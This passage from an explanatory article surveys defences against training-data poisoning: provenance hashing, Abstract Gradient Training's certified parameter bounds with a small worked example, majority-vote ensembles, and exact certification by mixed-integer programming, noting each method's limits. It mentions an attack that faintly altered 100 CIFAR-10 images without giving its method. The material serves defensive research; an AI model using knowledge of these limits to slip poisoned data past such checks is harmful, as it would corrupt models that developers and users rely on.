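Rosser and colleagues also suggest tracking data provenance, or recording where each example came from and what has happened to it since. One common technique stores a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. Anyone with the hashes of the original CIFAR-10 pictures could immediately find Infusion's 100 altered ones, however faint the edits.

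Fingerprints can't reveal an edit made before the first fingerprint was recorded. Web pages also change often for legitimate reasons, so a changed fingerprint shows only that the page changed. Provenance checks therefore protect a stable, published dataset much better than a fresh crawl of the web.

Bouaziz and colleagues' secret prompts would not help here, because they show who trained on a dataset but not whether its documents are safe.

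### Guarantees against bounded edits

Filters and tracing look for edits that someone has made, whereas certification proves a limit on what any edits within a given budget could achieve, including edits from methods that nobody has invented yet. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates such limits during training. It tracks the lowest and highest possible values of each parameter instead of a single value. At every step, it works out the range of gradients that could arise if up to n examples changed by at most ε each, and updates the parameter ranges to match. The final ranges contain every model that the allowed edits could produce. If all of those models would label a photograph correctly, the allowed edits cannot cause a mistake on it.

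The guarantee is valid, but the ranges are often much too wide. An example is fitting the line y = θx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2), starting at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.1, when an attacker can move the third input anywhere between 2.9 and 3.1.

| | Values of θ that are really possible | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 0.360 to 0.373 | 0.360 to 0.373 |
| After step 2 | 0.559 to 0.565 | 0.546 to 0.579 |

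After two steps, the calculated range is almost six times too wide because it allows the third input to be 2.9 in one part of the calculation and 3.1 in another, which can't happen. In a long training run, these errors accumulate.

Training with this calculation usually takes less than twice as long. Sosnin and colleagues got useful limits for a network with one hidden layer of 50 units that predicts household electricity use, even when every example could change slightly. The guarantees were weaker for wider or deeper networks. For larger image networks, the researchers certified only the training of the last layer or layers.

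In one such case, they fine-tuned the last layer of a small network on retinal scans, using 6,000 scans per step. Once an attacker could change about 500 of these by more than 0.02 per pixel (about 5 steps on the 255-step scale), the guaranteed accuracy fell below the network's accuracy before fine-tuning. The method works best with few passes, large batches and two classes. Infusion's classifier would be a much harder case because it has ten classes, all its layers are trained, and each step uses only 16 pictures.

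For handwritten digits with changed labels, an older approach gave stronger guarantees than Abstract Gradient Training. It trains 3,000 models on separate parts of the data and takes a majority vote, so each altered example can affect only one vote. This took about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for Abstract Gradient Training.

For very small models, it is possible to calculate exactly the most damage a data-poisoning attack can do. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. If the solver finishes, it returns the most damaging allowed attack and a proof that none is worse.

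All the models tested had a single linear layer, and their training sets contained 80 to 320 examples. On a set of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker could change fewer than six labels. When the attacker could change more, the solver still gave a valid limit, though not necessarily the tightest. Each result also holds for only one random starting point and one order of the examples, so a developer who changes either must redo the calculation. The equations cover small changes to the inputs, but in the published experiments the attacker changed labels or replaced whole examples.
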